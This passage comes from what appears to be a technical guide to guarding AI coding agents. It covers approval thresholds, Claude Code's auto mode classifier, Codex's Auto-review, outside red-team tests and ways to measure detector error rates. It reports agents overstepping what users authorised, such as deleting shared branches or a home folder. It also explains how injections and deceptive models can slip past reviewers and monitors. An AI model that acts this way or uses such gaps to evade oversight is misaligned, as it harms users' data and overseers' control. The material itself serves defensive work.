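| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 100% | 44.4% | 1.00 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | 62.5% | 100% | 37.5% | 1.00 | 1.60 | 0.60 |

At most 3.7 percent of attacks succeeded without a defence. For Sonnet, the percentages imply that the cautious prompt prevented one attack out of 27 and made it miss five more emergencies out of nine. That supports the argument, but the samples are too small to rank the defences precisely. With the gate, GPT-5 improved by about two emergencies out of eight. The researchers assigned the costs used in the harm scores and counted an attack as contained once a person received it.

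Asking for approval only after the detector flags something suits urgent work in which attacks are rare. It is riskier for a large wire transfer.

### How often people catch a dangerous action

With several of these gates, an attack counts as stopped once it reaches a person. Anthropic tested that assumption with 1,053 paid testers doing coding work. Partway through each session, a research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Claude Code's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

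People refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, but it is consistent with the test result. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents, which suggests they pay more attention to plans, though they may reject a plan because they want a different approach rather than because they see a danger.

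The company was testing its own product and used the results to justify making automated review the default. The testers had no projects of their own to protect in the test environment, which may have made them careless, but they also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The published comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones the classifier would have stopped.

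In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found that people did much better in a shorter test. The 113 participants, none of them software workers, supervised an agent through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants asked to review every action blocked 59.6 percent of the seven overreaching actions. Those asked to review only the ten actions a model had selected blocked 53.9 percent, so fewer prompts didn't make them more careful, at least in a session of about 11 minutes.

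A third group wrote standing rules in advance and blocked only about 40 percent of unwanted actions. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions the agent asked about. In this study, the agent overstepped without an attacker's help and the prompts were in plain language, which may explain part of the difference from the coding test.

Too many approval prompts can also lead people to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found automatic approval in 80 of them. Some of these users were avoiding hundreds of prompts per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than trust, so a gateway shouldn't treat a run of approvals as permission to stop asking.

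### The threshold with an imperfect approver

The earlier upper threshold assumed that stopping a call always prevents the attack. If stopping a call means asking a person to approve it, that assumption holds only if the person never approves an attack. Suppose a call has a 5 percent chance of being an attack, a missed attack costs $1,000, and asking about a legitimate call costs $5 of someone's time. As before, the guard model catches 90 percent of attacks, wrongly flags 2 percent of legitimate calls, and costs 5 cents per check.

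| Choice | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Allow the call | $50.00 |
| Send it to the guard model | $5.15 |
| Ask someone who catches every attack | $4.75 |
| Ask someone who catches 75.8%, as with the best design in the volunteer study | $16.85 |
| Ask someone who catches 13.6%, as in the coding test | $47.95 |
| Ask someone who catches 5%, as after 50 prompts | $52.25 |

A perfect approver costs slightly less than the guard model. The average tester is barely better than no check, and a tired tester is worse than no check because each interruption costs $5 and she stops too few attacks to make up for it.

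If h is the share of attacks the person catches, asking her instead of the guard model is cheaper when:

p > ((1 − f)F − g) / ((1 − f)F + (h − r)M)

If h is 100 percent, this gives the earlier threshold of 4.6 percent. The threshold rises to 8.8 percent when h is 95 percent, and to about 99 percent when h is 90 percent, which is the guard model's own catch rate. A person who catches fewer attacks than the guard model shouldn't replace it.

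A person could instead review the calls that the guard model flags. If a call had a 5 percent chance of being an attack before the check, a flag raises that to about 70 percent. Refusing the flagged call costs about $1.50 on average. Asking a reviewer who catches 75.8 percent of attacks costs about $172 on average, because the reviewer will approve the rest. Asking is better only if refusing a legitimate call would cost more than about $580, as it might with a court deadline. Otherwise, the gateway should refuse the call and let the agent try another approach.

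She could also review calls that the guard model has cleared. The earlier invoice payment had a 0.1 percent chance of being an attack, and a safe verdict lowers that to about 0.01 percent. At $60 an hour, a 33-second decision costs 55 cents. Confirmation is then worthwhile for payments above about $7,000 if she catches 75.8 percent of attacks, or above about $40,000 if she catches 13.6 percent. In the earlier table, the manager confirms every payment to a new account, which is too many if most are small.

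Even these figures may overstate how much an approver helps, since they assume that she and the guard model make independent mistakes. In Anthropic's test, people refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. An approver who reads the same command as the guard model, but less carefully, adds very little protection.

The system should ask the manager for approval when she knows something the guard model can't find out, such as whether she agreed to pay a new supplier or whether an outside lawyer should receive a file, and when the possible loss is large and hard to reverse. Approval requests should also be rare enough that she still reads them. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending people the cases in which the monitoring software lacks evidence and telling them what is missing. If the manager is asked "Did this supplier change its bank account?", for example,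 she can phone the supplier before she answers.

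## Two deployed examples from coding agents

A coding agent does much of its work through shell commands, typed instructions that can do almost anything the user's account allows. If the agent asks the user to approve each one, the user soon faces a long run of prompts, which made people less careful in Anthropic's test with paid testers. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can now send most of these approval requests to a guard model instead.

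### One command in Claude Code's auto mode

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, and her colleagues share copies of them on a server. The agent lists the server's branches, selects those whose names match a pattern, and proposes a command to delete them. Anthropic adapted this case from its log of its own agents' mistakes. In auto mode, Claude Code uses three tiers to decide whether the command can run.

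The first tier exempts tools that can't change anything, such as file reading and text search, and commands that the user's own rules allow. Auto mode still applies narrow rules, such as one for a code formatter, but ignores rules broad enough to run any code, such as one that allows every command starting with `python`. Those broad rules would let the most dangerous commands skip the guard model. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had created a rule that lets shell commands run without a prompt.

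The second tier exempts edits to files in the project folder, which the developer can review and undo through version control. Deleting branches on a server fits neither exemption, so the command goes to the third tier, a guard model that Anthropic calls the classifier.

The classifier's first stage outputs one token and has instructions to err towards blocking. Only flagged commands go to the second stage, which writes out its reasoning before deciding. Anthropic expects the classifier to block this deletion because the request was vague, the damage can't be undone, and the developer may have meant only the branches on her own machine.

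Both stages follow the same fixed instructions, which tell them to judge a command by what it would do, even if it looks harmless. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script's contents. It treats several commands joined together as one action. Anything the agent chose on its own is unauthorised until the user approves it, and a question such as "can we fix this?" does not count as approval. An organisation can add its own trusted systems, kinds of action to block, and exceptions.

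The agent receives the denial with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach instead of trying to bypass the block. It might delete only the local branches, or ask the developer which ones she meant. If the session reaches the denial limit and returns to manual approval, auto mode resumes once she approves an action.

If the classifier allows a command, the injection probe described earlier scans the result before the agent reads it. To do harm, an injection usually has to get past the probe, redirect the agent, and make it issue a command that the classifier, which never saw the injected text, judges to be safe and wanted. Anthropic's engineering post gives no error rate for the probe alone, so it's hard to tell how much it contributes.

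Agents that delegate work need extra checks. When Claude Code starts a subagent to handle part of a task, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so any task would look authorised. The classifier therefore checks the instruction before the subagent starts, while the developer's words are still available for comparison. It also reviews the subagent's actions at the end, in case an injection redirected it partway through. If the classifier flags those actions, it adds a warning to the subagent's report but doesn't withhold the report.

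### Why the classifier reads so little

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes all of the agent's prose, because an agent trying to finish a task can write a convincing but false justification, such as a claim that the user approved the step earlier.

It also removes tool results, because injections usually arrive in them. Suppose a file contains instructions for the agent to send the project's passwords to an outside address. The classifier never receives the file's contents, but it can still detect that the agent's command sends passwords to an address the developer didn't mention.

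When Anthropic also gave the classifier the agent's prose and the tool results, it did worse on a set of overeager actions, in which the agent does more than the user authorised. Anthropic suggests that a shorter transcript is easier for the classifier to read and gives the agent's framing less chance to influence it. A version given only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

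The drawback is that the classifier can't trace where a value came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up. *Agent-Sentry* gives its judge short excerpts for such questions, but Anthropic chose to go without that information.

Claude Code now makes up for part of this loss by collecting some facts itself, so that they don't depend on the agent's account of what it is doing. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, it checks the state of the project's files and shows the classifier the result. It also checks whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted.

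According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for a project. A developer who downloads someone else's project should therefore inspect that file first, because the classifier will read whatever a stranger wrote in it.

### What the second stage gains and loses

Anthropic measured the first stage alone and then both stages together.

| Test set | What the figure measures | First stage alone | Both stages |
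|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cleared about 95 percent of the false alarms, but it also cleared some actions that should have been blocked. The share of overeager actions caught fell from 93.4 percent after the first stage to 83 percent after the second, so the second stage wrongly cleared about 11 percent of those the first had flagged. For data leaks, the share fell from 98.2 to 94.3 percent, so it wrongly cleared about 4 percent.

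Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the cost of each error. Suppose one call in 1,000 is dangerous and the error rates for overeager actions apply. Over 10,000 calls, the second stage prevents about 810 false alarms but misses one more of the ten dangerous actions. That is worthwhile if a miss costs less than about 780 false alarms, or $3,900 at the earlier price of $5 each. When the agent recovers from a false alarm by itself, the alarm costs far less than $5, so the dollar limit is lower too. For the agent's most destructive actions, a designer could skip the second stage and act on the first stage's verdict.

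Even with a false-positive rate of 0.4 percent, a session with 100 such calls has a 33 percent chance of at least one incorrect block, if the errors are independent. A gate that ended the session at the first block would be unusable for long tasks. At Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, about 10 percent of sessions include a denial, though that figure includes both correct and incorrect denials.

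In each of the 52 overeager actions, the agent was trying to do what the user wanted and went too far, so none of them is a prompt injection. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set leaves out any that nobody noticed. The first-stage figure can't be a simple count, since 6.6 percent of 52 is 3.4 actions. It may be an average over repeated runs.

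The synthetic leaks are closer to what an injected agent would do, and many disguise the data or its destination. But that test starts from the dangerous command, so it doesn't measure how often an injection gets the agent to propose one.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, when a developer asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Its documentation now describes a strict standard for consent. To clear a block on this kind of action, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as which branch to overwrite. The approval normally covers one action. The documentation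 doesn't give a new miss rate.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, so part of the difference may come from the kinds of work people do in each. Anthropic still recommends that users manually review high-stakes changes to production systems.

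### Auto mode by November 2026

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as a research preview for Team customers. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, by weihaoqu, dates the preview to 24 March 2026. From 14 August, auto mode was the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans. By late November, the documentation listed it as the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, except for organisations with a special configuration for health data. The default classifier model had changed from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5.

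In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now do the review as part of the agent's own model requests, without separate calls to the classifier. If an organisation routes Claude Code through its own gateway and the gateway drops the request for review, Claude Code goes back to separate calls. If the gateway cuts responses short or rewrites the review results, Claude Code denies the action. The documentation describes the removal of tool results only for the separate calls, so an auditor shouldn't assume that the server's check also excludes them.

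Some commands no longer reach the classifier. If Claude Code recognises a command to delete the user's home folder or the root of the disk, it asks the user in the terminal and denies the command if there is no answer within two minutes. A fixed rule makes sense here because there is rarely a good reason to run such a command.

When Claude Code's auto mode was new, an unattended run stopped at the denial limit because there was nobody to ask. Now Claude Code refuses the action and lets the agent keep working, so an injected agent can go on trying. In a feature called Code Mode, the classifier reviews the agent's code once before it runs but not the tool calls inside it. A user's instruction such as "don't push" applies only while it remains in the transcript, and Claude Code may remove it when shortening a long conversation. The documentation recommends a fixed deny rule for any restriction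 the user needs to guarantee.

### The same command in Codex

By default, Codex works in a sandbox where it can read files, edit those in chosen folders and run local commands, but has no network access. The command to delete branches on a server needs the network, so the agent must ask permission to run it outside the sandbox. With Auto-review on, the request goes to a second Codex agent instead of the developer.

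According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, other requests that trigger a review include blocked network connections, edits outside the permitted folders, visits to new websites, and calls to connected tools whose labels or settings require approval. Anything the sandbox already allows runs without review. When Codex operates desktop applications, it still asks the user for access to each one.

The reviewer gets more context than Claude Code's classifier. It receives a compact transcript with the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their results, and the exact request, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks to fill in missing context, though it rarely does. For the branch deletion, it could list the branches and work out whose they are. The extra context can also expose it to an attacker's text or an agent's mistaken justification.

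The reviewer approves or denies the request and gives its reasons. It can approve a risky action if the user has clearly asked for it. After a denial, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround. The agent must either continue with a much safer alternative or stop and ask. The agent's turn ends after three denials in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn.

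After a denial, the user can approve one retry of that exact action. The reviewer checks the retry too and can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

When a review times out, Codex reports the timeout separately from a denial and tells the agent that it doesn't prove the action is unsafe. The documentation doesn't cover other failures, such as an unreadable answer from the reviewer. An operator should test both cases with a harmless command, because the agent may treat a timeout as a reason to try again.

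Broad permission rules weaken this gate too. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own users allowed every command starting with `python` to run outside the sandbox. OpenAI's documentation warns against such rules, and Claude Code sets them aside when auto mode begins.

OpenAI (2026) puts further controls around the reviewer for its internal use of Codex. Administrators require Codex to stay in the sandbox, and users can't override this setting. Network rules allow expected sites, block some others and require approval for unfamiliar ones. Codex also logs prompts, approval decisions and tool results, so the security team can work out why an agent did something unusual.

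### What OpenAI measured

Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them (93 percent) without review, which accounts for most of the reduction in reviewing. With manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. The reviewer approved 713 of these and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after three it stopped to ask the user.

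The reviewer in these results was GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to a low level of reasoning.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests that users had approved | 99.1% approved |
| Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% denied |
| Synthetic injections that run outside code, steal secrets or upload data | 99.3% denied |
| Synthetic injections of all kinds, including deletion and tampering | 90.2% denied |
| MonitoringBench, hard version | At least one action denied in 96.1% of cases |

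The first row implies that the reviewer denied 0.9 percent of requests that users had approved. Some of these denials were correct, since people also approve dangerous commands. The drop from 99.3 to 90.2 percent depends on what counts as dangerous. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer mostly allowed the remaining cases because they weren't serious enough to deny, and that researchers often agreed.

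These figures don't show whether the reviewer or Claude Code's classifier is better. The reviewer caught 90 percent of OpenAI's synthetic overeager cases and the classifier caught 83 percent of Anthropic's real ones, but the gap could be due to one set being harder. The false-positive rates also have different denominators, because OpenAI counted only requests to leave the sandbox.

In OpenAI's attack tests, people and automated systems sometimes misled the reviewer into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that Auto-review isn't a defence against a model that deliberately hides its aims. Such a model could write a harmless-looking request, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions.

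Some of the damage happens because people turn these protections off. In July 2026, users reported that Codex had deleted their files. Thibault Sottiaux said this was most common when Codex ran with full access, without the sandbox or Auto-review (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model tried to change the setting that names the user's home folder so that it pointed to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. OpenAI had looked at only a handful of reports, too few to estimate how much the protections reduce the risk.

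OpenAI has kept changing the reviewer. According to Vaughan (2026), who blogs about Codex, an update to the reviewer's prompt on 9 July 2026 made it treat routine uploads to private projects as data theft, and OpenAI reverted the change. A prompt edit can therefore shift a guard model's false-positive rate even when the model stays the same. *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that a patch on 5 August introduced safer review defaults for models with strong hacking skills. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a command-line option, added in the next version, that turns on Auto-review within the sandbox.

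Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists another change on 18 November that reserves part of the reviewer's context for selected results of code the agent has run.

### How the designs differ

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that skip review | Reads, edits in the project folder, and commands under narrow user rules | Anything the sandbox or the user's rules allow |
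| Agent's prose | Removed | Visible updates included, hidden reasoning left out |
| Tool results | Removed from separate classifier calls | Relevant ones included |
| How the guard model decides | One-token answer, then written reasoning if flagged | One reviewing agent, which can run read-only checks |
| Scan of tool results for injections | Separate probe, which adds a warning | Not part of Auto-review |
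| Repeated denials | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Ends the turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
| No verdict | Denies the action | Reports a timeout to the agent, separately from a denial |
| User's power to override | Can lift some blocks by naming the exact action | Can request one retry, which the reviewer may refuse |

Codex depends less on its guard model for routine work than Claude Code does. If an injection leads the agent to run a local script that tries to send data out, the sandbox blocks network access even though no model has read the script. Claude Code also has a sandbox for shell commands, but it is separate from auto mode, and a team has to check that it is on. Once the Codex reviewer approves a command, it runs outside the sandbox, so a harmful command approved by mistake runs without that protection.

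Auto mode's narrower input gives injected text fewer ways to reach the guard model. The Codex reviewer can check where a value came from, so it might approve a legitimate cancellation of job abc123 that Claude Code's classifier would block. Neither company has published a test of the other's design that isolates the effect of this choice, so the better design for a team depends on whether its agents mostly read trusted internal data or text from strangers.

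### Tests by outside companies

Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack auto mode for two weeks. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public.

Apollo retested the classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. Over both the shared and the unseen attacks, its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. The result on unseen attacks is better evidence because it shows that the changes did more than fix known examples. Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses, so 7 percent is not an estimate of its miss rate in everyday work.

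Anthropic also commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to run a comparison with Codex. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 indirect injection scenarios and ran each ten times, for 720 attempts. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as data theft or financial fraud. Trajectory Labs withheld the scenarios from Anthropic and used the product versions available on 17 July 2026.

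| Agent | Attacks that succeeded with no guard model | Attacks that succeeded with the guard model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% for each |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The zero says little about how well auto mode works, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without it. An average attack success rate of 0.09 percent over three models would mean about two successes in 2,160 attempts. Codex's Auto-review mode, which users have to turn on, had far more attacks to stop. The success rate in that mode was about 69 percent lower than with full access, though some of that reduction may be due to the sandbox, which full access also turns off.

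Codex's 5.83 percent looks inconsistent with OpenAI's finding that the reviewer denied 99.3 percent of some injections because the two tests measured different things. OpenAI gave the reviewer dangerous requests to judge, while Trajectory Labs followed each attack from the injected text to the harm, and an attack can succeed without triggering a review.

Several features of the test limit the comparison. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and didn't adapt them to GPT-5.6 Sol, the newer Claude models or either guard model. It also connected both agents to a browser through its own software, which left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension. OpenAI's models did worse on browser tasks, so the missing safeguards could have raised Codex's figure. Anthropic says the results measure the underlying models more than complete products. It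 also paid for the test and published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default.

Anthropic notes in a footnote that OpenAI had just released a new version of Auto-review, which could change the result. Anthropic has since replaced or moved much of its own review system too. The figures are for both products as they were in July, so a team choosing between them now would have to repeat the test on current versions with its own agents' tools.

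## Testing the gate and watching it in use

A team can use published error rates to decide which detectors and guard models are worth trying, but it has to measure how well they work on its own agents' traffic. The team collects harmless traffic and attacks, runs the gate for a while without blocking anything, and sets the thresholds from the results. It then turns on blocking for the most dangerous actions and extends it to others as the measurements allow.

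### Harmless text that reads like an attack

Most of the harmless traffic can come from the agents' own logs. A few weeks of tool results and proposed calls will show the usual false-alarm rate, but may contain few of the texts that are hardest to classify. The team should add some, such as support tickets, installation guides, security bulletins and emails in which a manager gives orders to staff.

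Harmless text that resembles instructions can cause false alarms. In an example from *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025), an agent had to copy ingredients to a grocery list, and the filter removed harmless text from a recipe file that listed its cooking steps under "Instructions". The defences in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) raised false alarms on 5.7 percent of harmless retrieved texts, mostly ones with instruction-like language, such as technical documentation.

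A detector can do very well on an ordinary test and still flag many harmless prompts. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained one that reached an F1 of 0.988, but it flagged 31 percent of 872 harmless prompts chosen from public collections because they touched on subjects such as security or system prompts. The researchers also took harmless prompts from their stress test and wrapped them in JSON (a data format that many tools return), padded them with other text, or added an official-looking prefix. The detector flagged 81 percent of these. Both rates come from deliberately difficult text, so everyday rates should be lower.

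Extra training on harmless text that resembles an attack nearly eliminated false alarms on examples Shire and Kim wrote themselves, but most of the false alarms on the public prompts remained. A team should therefore take its awkward examples from real documents where it can.

Results vary widely on NotInject, the set of harmless prompts full of words common in attacks. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1 percent of ordinary harmless prompts. On NotInject, ProtectAI's classifier then flagged 46 percent, the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged 19 percent, and the smaller version flagged 13 percent. *Safety Reconstructed* reports that the guard model LLaDA-Guard flagged none, while Granite, another guard model, flagged 1.8 percent of prompts with one trigger word and 10.6 percent of those with three. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *PIGuard*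 gives 8.4 percent for that classifier, which was trained to reduce these false alarms, but includes a warning that the model may have seen some of the test data in training.

A team can check whether a detector reacts to single words by testing it on sets of three nearly identical texts, as in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The first text is harmless, the second adds a word common in attacks, and the third adds a neutral technical word of similar length. If only the second raises an alarm, that word is the cause. In the paper's tests, one such word increased false refusals by up to 50 percent.

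Li and colleagues also put two harmless questions in one prompt. A model retrained to resist injections refused 6 percent of the first questions and 90 percent of the second. The team should therefore place its awkward instructions near the end of some documents as well as the start.

### Attacks from several sources

A detector can learn what a particular collection of attacks looks like instead of what makes them attacks. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on 18 collections of attacks and harmless text, then tested them both the usual way, on new items from the same collections, and a stricter way, on a whole collection left out of training.

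Fomin compared the results by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless text. For a detector built on Llama-3.1-8B, AUC fell from 99.6 percent in the usual test to 91.2 percent in the stricter one. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8 to 16.5 percentage points. The Llama-based detector wrongly flagged about 1 percent of harmless emails from Enron when its training had included other Enron emails, and about 17 percent when it hadn't, though the two samples differed in size.

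Thresholds also transfer poorly. With thresholds set on ordinary prompts, the three detectors Biswas tested missed between 1 and 97 percent of attacks, depending on the detector and the kind of attack. When documents carried instructions that changed what the model did but contained nothing harmful, the detectors missed 69, 69 and 97 percent of the attacks. The single filter that the SCOUT researchers trained also did far worse on other tests than on its home test.

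A team should therefore combine several published collections with test injections planted in copies of its own tool results, attacks written by people who know its agents, and any real incidents. It should keep at least one whole source out of training and setting thresholds, and use it for the final test. All reworded versions of an attack should stay on the same side of that split, as in PIDS-Bench, so that the final test doesn't include near-copies of attacks the team has already used to train the guard or set its thresholds.

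Real traffic alone won't supply enough attacks for testing. Trębacz and colleagues used real requests to measure how often Codex's reviewer interfered with work, but they used synthetic cases to measure safety because OpenAI's internal traffic contained too few of the rarer dangerous situations. Scores on fixed attack sets overstate protection against attackers who adapt, even when the attacks were held back for testing.

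The team should report misses and false alarms separately, because overall accuracy can hide either. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) uses data from a public contest in which participants tried to attack an email assistant. Fewer than 1 percent of attempts fully succeeded, so a model that always predicted the attack would fail would be over 99 percent accurate without identifying any successful attack.

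### Running without enforcement and setting thresholds

Next, the team runs the gate on live traffic in recording mode. The gateway computes scores, calls the guard model and logs what it would have done, but existing permissions and approvals still determine which requests go through. The run should be long enough to include unusual periods, such as the end of a month, when the finance team makes most of its payments.

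People then label the calls that the gate would have stopped, along with a random sample of the rest. The team can use one part of the data to set thresholds, either with the cost formulas given earlier or with a limit on false alarms, and another part to measure the error rates.

The thresholds have to be set using the kind of text the gate will check. Biswas also tested Qwen2.5-7B as a judge and found that it scored behaviour-changing attacks above harmless documents about 91 percent of the time. But it missed 80.5 percent of those attacks, because its threshold was set on standalone prompts and it scored documents much lower than those prompts.

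Thresholds also have to be set again after every change to a detector or a guard prompt. When Shire and Kim trained the same detector five times, changing only the random seed, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.90. Fomin tried four wordings of a judge prompt, which caught between 11 and 93 percent of indirect injections. The wording that caught 93 percent also flagged 91 percent of the harmless emails in one test set.

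Some false alarms will remain at any useful threshold. Shire and Kim's detector gave about a third of the harmless prompts in their stress test a score of 0.9 or more. To keep its F1 at 0.95, it had to flag at least 23 percent of the public harmless prompts in that test on average. The team therefore needs to know how many of these false alarms the guard model clears and how long that takes.

A recording run can't show what an agent does after a denial. The agent might finish the task another way, ask the user, or give up, and the team will find out only when it starts enforcing denials.

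### Attacks that never reach the guard model

If the first-pass detector scores an attack below the threshold, it never reaches the guard model, so no count of verdicts includes it. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that agents read 100,000 tool results in a week and the gateway sends about 5,000 to the guard model. Reviewers confirm nine injections among those 5,000. The log would be the same whether the first pass had missed no injections or fifty.

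To estimate the misses, reviewers check a random sample of the 95,000 results that the gateway didn't dispatch. Suppose they read 2,000 and find one injection:

estimated misses = 95,000 × 1 ÷ 2,000 = 47.5

Adding the nine confirmed injections brings the estimated total to about 57, so the first pass missed around 84 percent of them. But this estimate is very uncertain because it is based on one find. The 95 percent interval runs from 1 to about 264 missed injections, or a miss rate of 10 to 97 percent. Even if the reviewers had found none, there could have been up to about 140 misses.

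Rarer attacks require larger samples. The last column of the table shows how many results reviewers would have to read to find about 16 injections, which is enough to narrow the interval to between 0.6 and 1.6 times the estimate.

| Injections missed per 95,000 undispatched results | Sample with a 95% chance of containing at least one | Sample expected to contain 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,800 | 15,200 |
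| 10 | 24,600 | 152,000, or all of 1.6 weeks |
| 1 | 90,250 | 1,520,000, or all of 16 weeks |

The sample has to include the lowest scores as well as those just below the threshold, because an attack can score close to zero. Every attack that the three detectors in Biswas's tests missed scored below 0.03. A gateway with a threshold of 0.5 would find none of those attacks by sampling only scores between 0.4 and 0.5.

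The sample can still concentrate on the most dangerous traffic. Suppose that, among calls not sent to the guard model, reviewers check half of those that send something outside the company and 1 percent of the rest. Each attack found in the first group then counts as two, and each one in the second as 100. This gives a much better estimate of the misses that could do serious damage. Exempt calls and their results need to be sampled too, because a wrong exemption creates the same blind spot.

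The guard model can do much of the reading overnight, when nobody is waiting. At about $0.0005 per review, the price in *AgentBouncer*, checking all 95,000 results would cost less than $50. A false-positive rate of 1 percent would leave people about 950 false alarms to review, and their time would cost far more than the model's. They should also read a random sample of the results the guard model cleared, because both detectors may miss the same attacks. Mixing a few known test injections into that sample will show how many the reviewers overlook.

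### How much a small test can show

Anthropic's 17 percent miss rate for auto mode came from only 52 real overeager actions, which means about nine misses. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives the range of true rates that fit such a result. For an observed rate p in n cases, the 95 percent interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

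Nine misses in 52 cases is consistent with a true miss rate of roughly 9 to 30 percent, so a rival product that missed 25 percent of a similar set might be no worse.

When a test finds no failures, a rule of thumb puts the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate at 3 divided by the number of independent cases. Anthropic's commissioned test ran 72 scenarios ten times each against every Claude model tested in auto mode, and none of the 720 attacks per model succeeded. If all the runs were independent, the upper bound would be about 0.4 percent. But an agent that resists a scenario once will probably resist it again. If only the scenarios are independent, the bound is about 4 percent, and the right figure lies between the two.

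A team that wants to show a miss rate below 1 percent therefore needs about 300 different attacks with no misses. Repeating 30 attacks ten times isn't enough. These calculations account only for chance, so they can't correct for test attacks that are easier than real ones, or for a gate built around its own test set, as the custom rules in the LivePI test partly were.

Labels add some error too. When two people independently labelled 200 of Shire and Kim's harmless prompts, they disagreed about whether one prompt was harmless. The interval for that disagreement rate is 0.1 to 2.8 percent, which is too small to explain false-alarm rates above 30 percent but would matter a great deal to a team trying to measure a rate of 0.5 percent.

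### Enforcing on the riskiest actions first

Enforcement should start with actions that the organisation can't undo, such as payments to new accounts, messages to outside addresses and uses of credentials. Wrongly allowing one of these does the most harm, and there are usually few enough calls for people to examine every denial. The team can start with one department and have someone available to reverse wrong denials quickly.

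Before the first real denial, the team should turn off the guard model and check that a harmless test payment stays on hold. The team should also send a known test injection through the whole system, and repeat both tests after each update.

If false alarms and delays stay within the limits for a few weeks, the team can extend enforcement to reversible changes, such as edits to shared files, and then to the remaining calls that aren't exempt. For lower-risk actions, the team can leave a random share of sessions in recording mode. If agents complete 92 percent of tasks in those sessions and 85 percent in the others, the gate is probably preventing them from completing seven tasks in every hundred.

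Each kind of action needs its own switch between only recording the guard model's verdicts and enforcing them. Otherwise, a burst of false alarms on file edits may lead someone to turn off the check on payments as well.

### What to record

After release, Trębacz and colleagues kept tracking how often Codex's actions went to review, the approval and rejection rates, the added delay, how often users overrode the reviewer, and which commands it flagged most. A general gateway needs to track similar measures, plus timeouts and task completion.

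| Signal | What a rise suggests | What a fall suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatch rate | An attack, a harmless mass mailing, or a new tool whose output resembles an attack | A detector has stopped running, or someone has added too broad an exemption |
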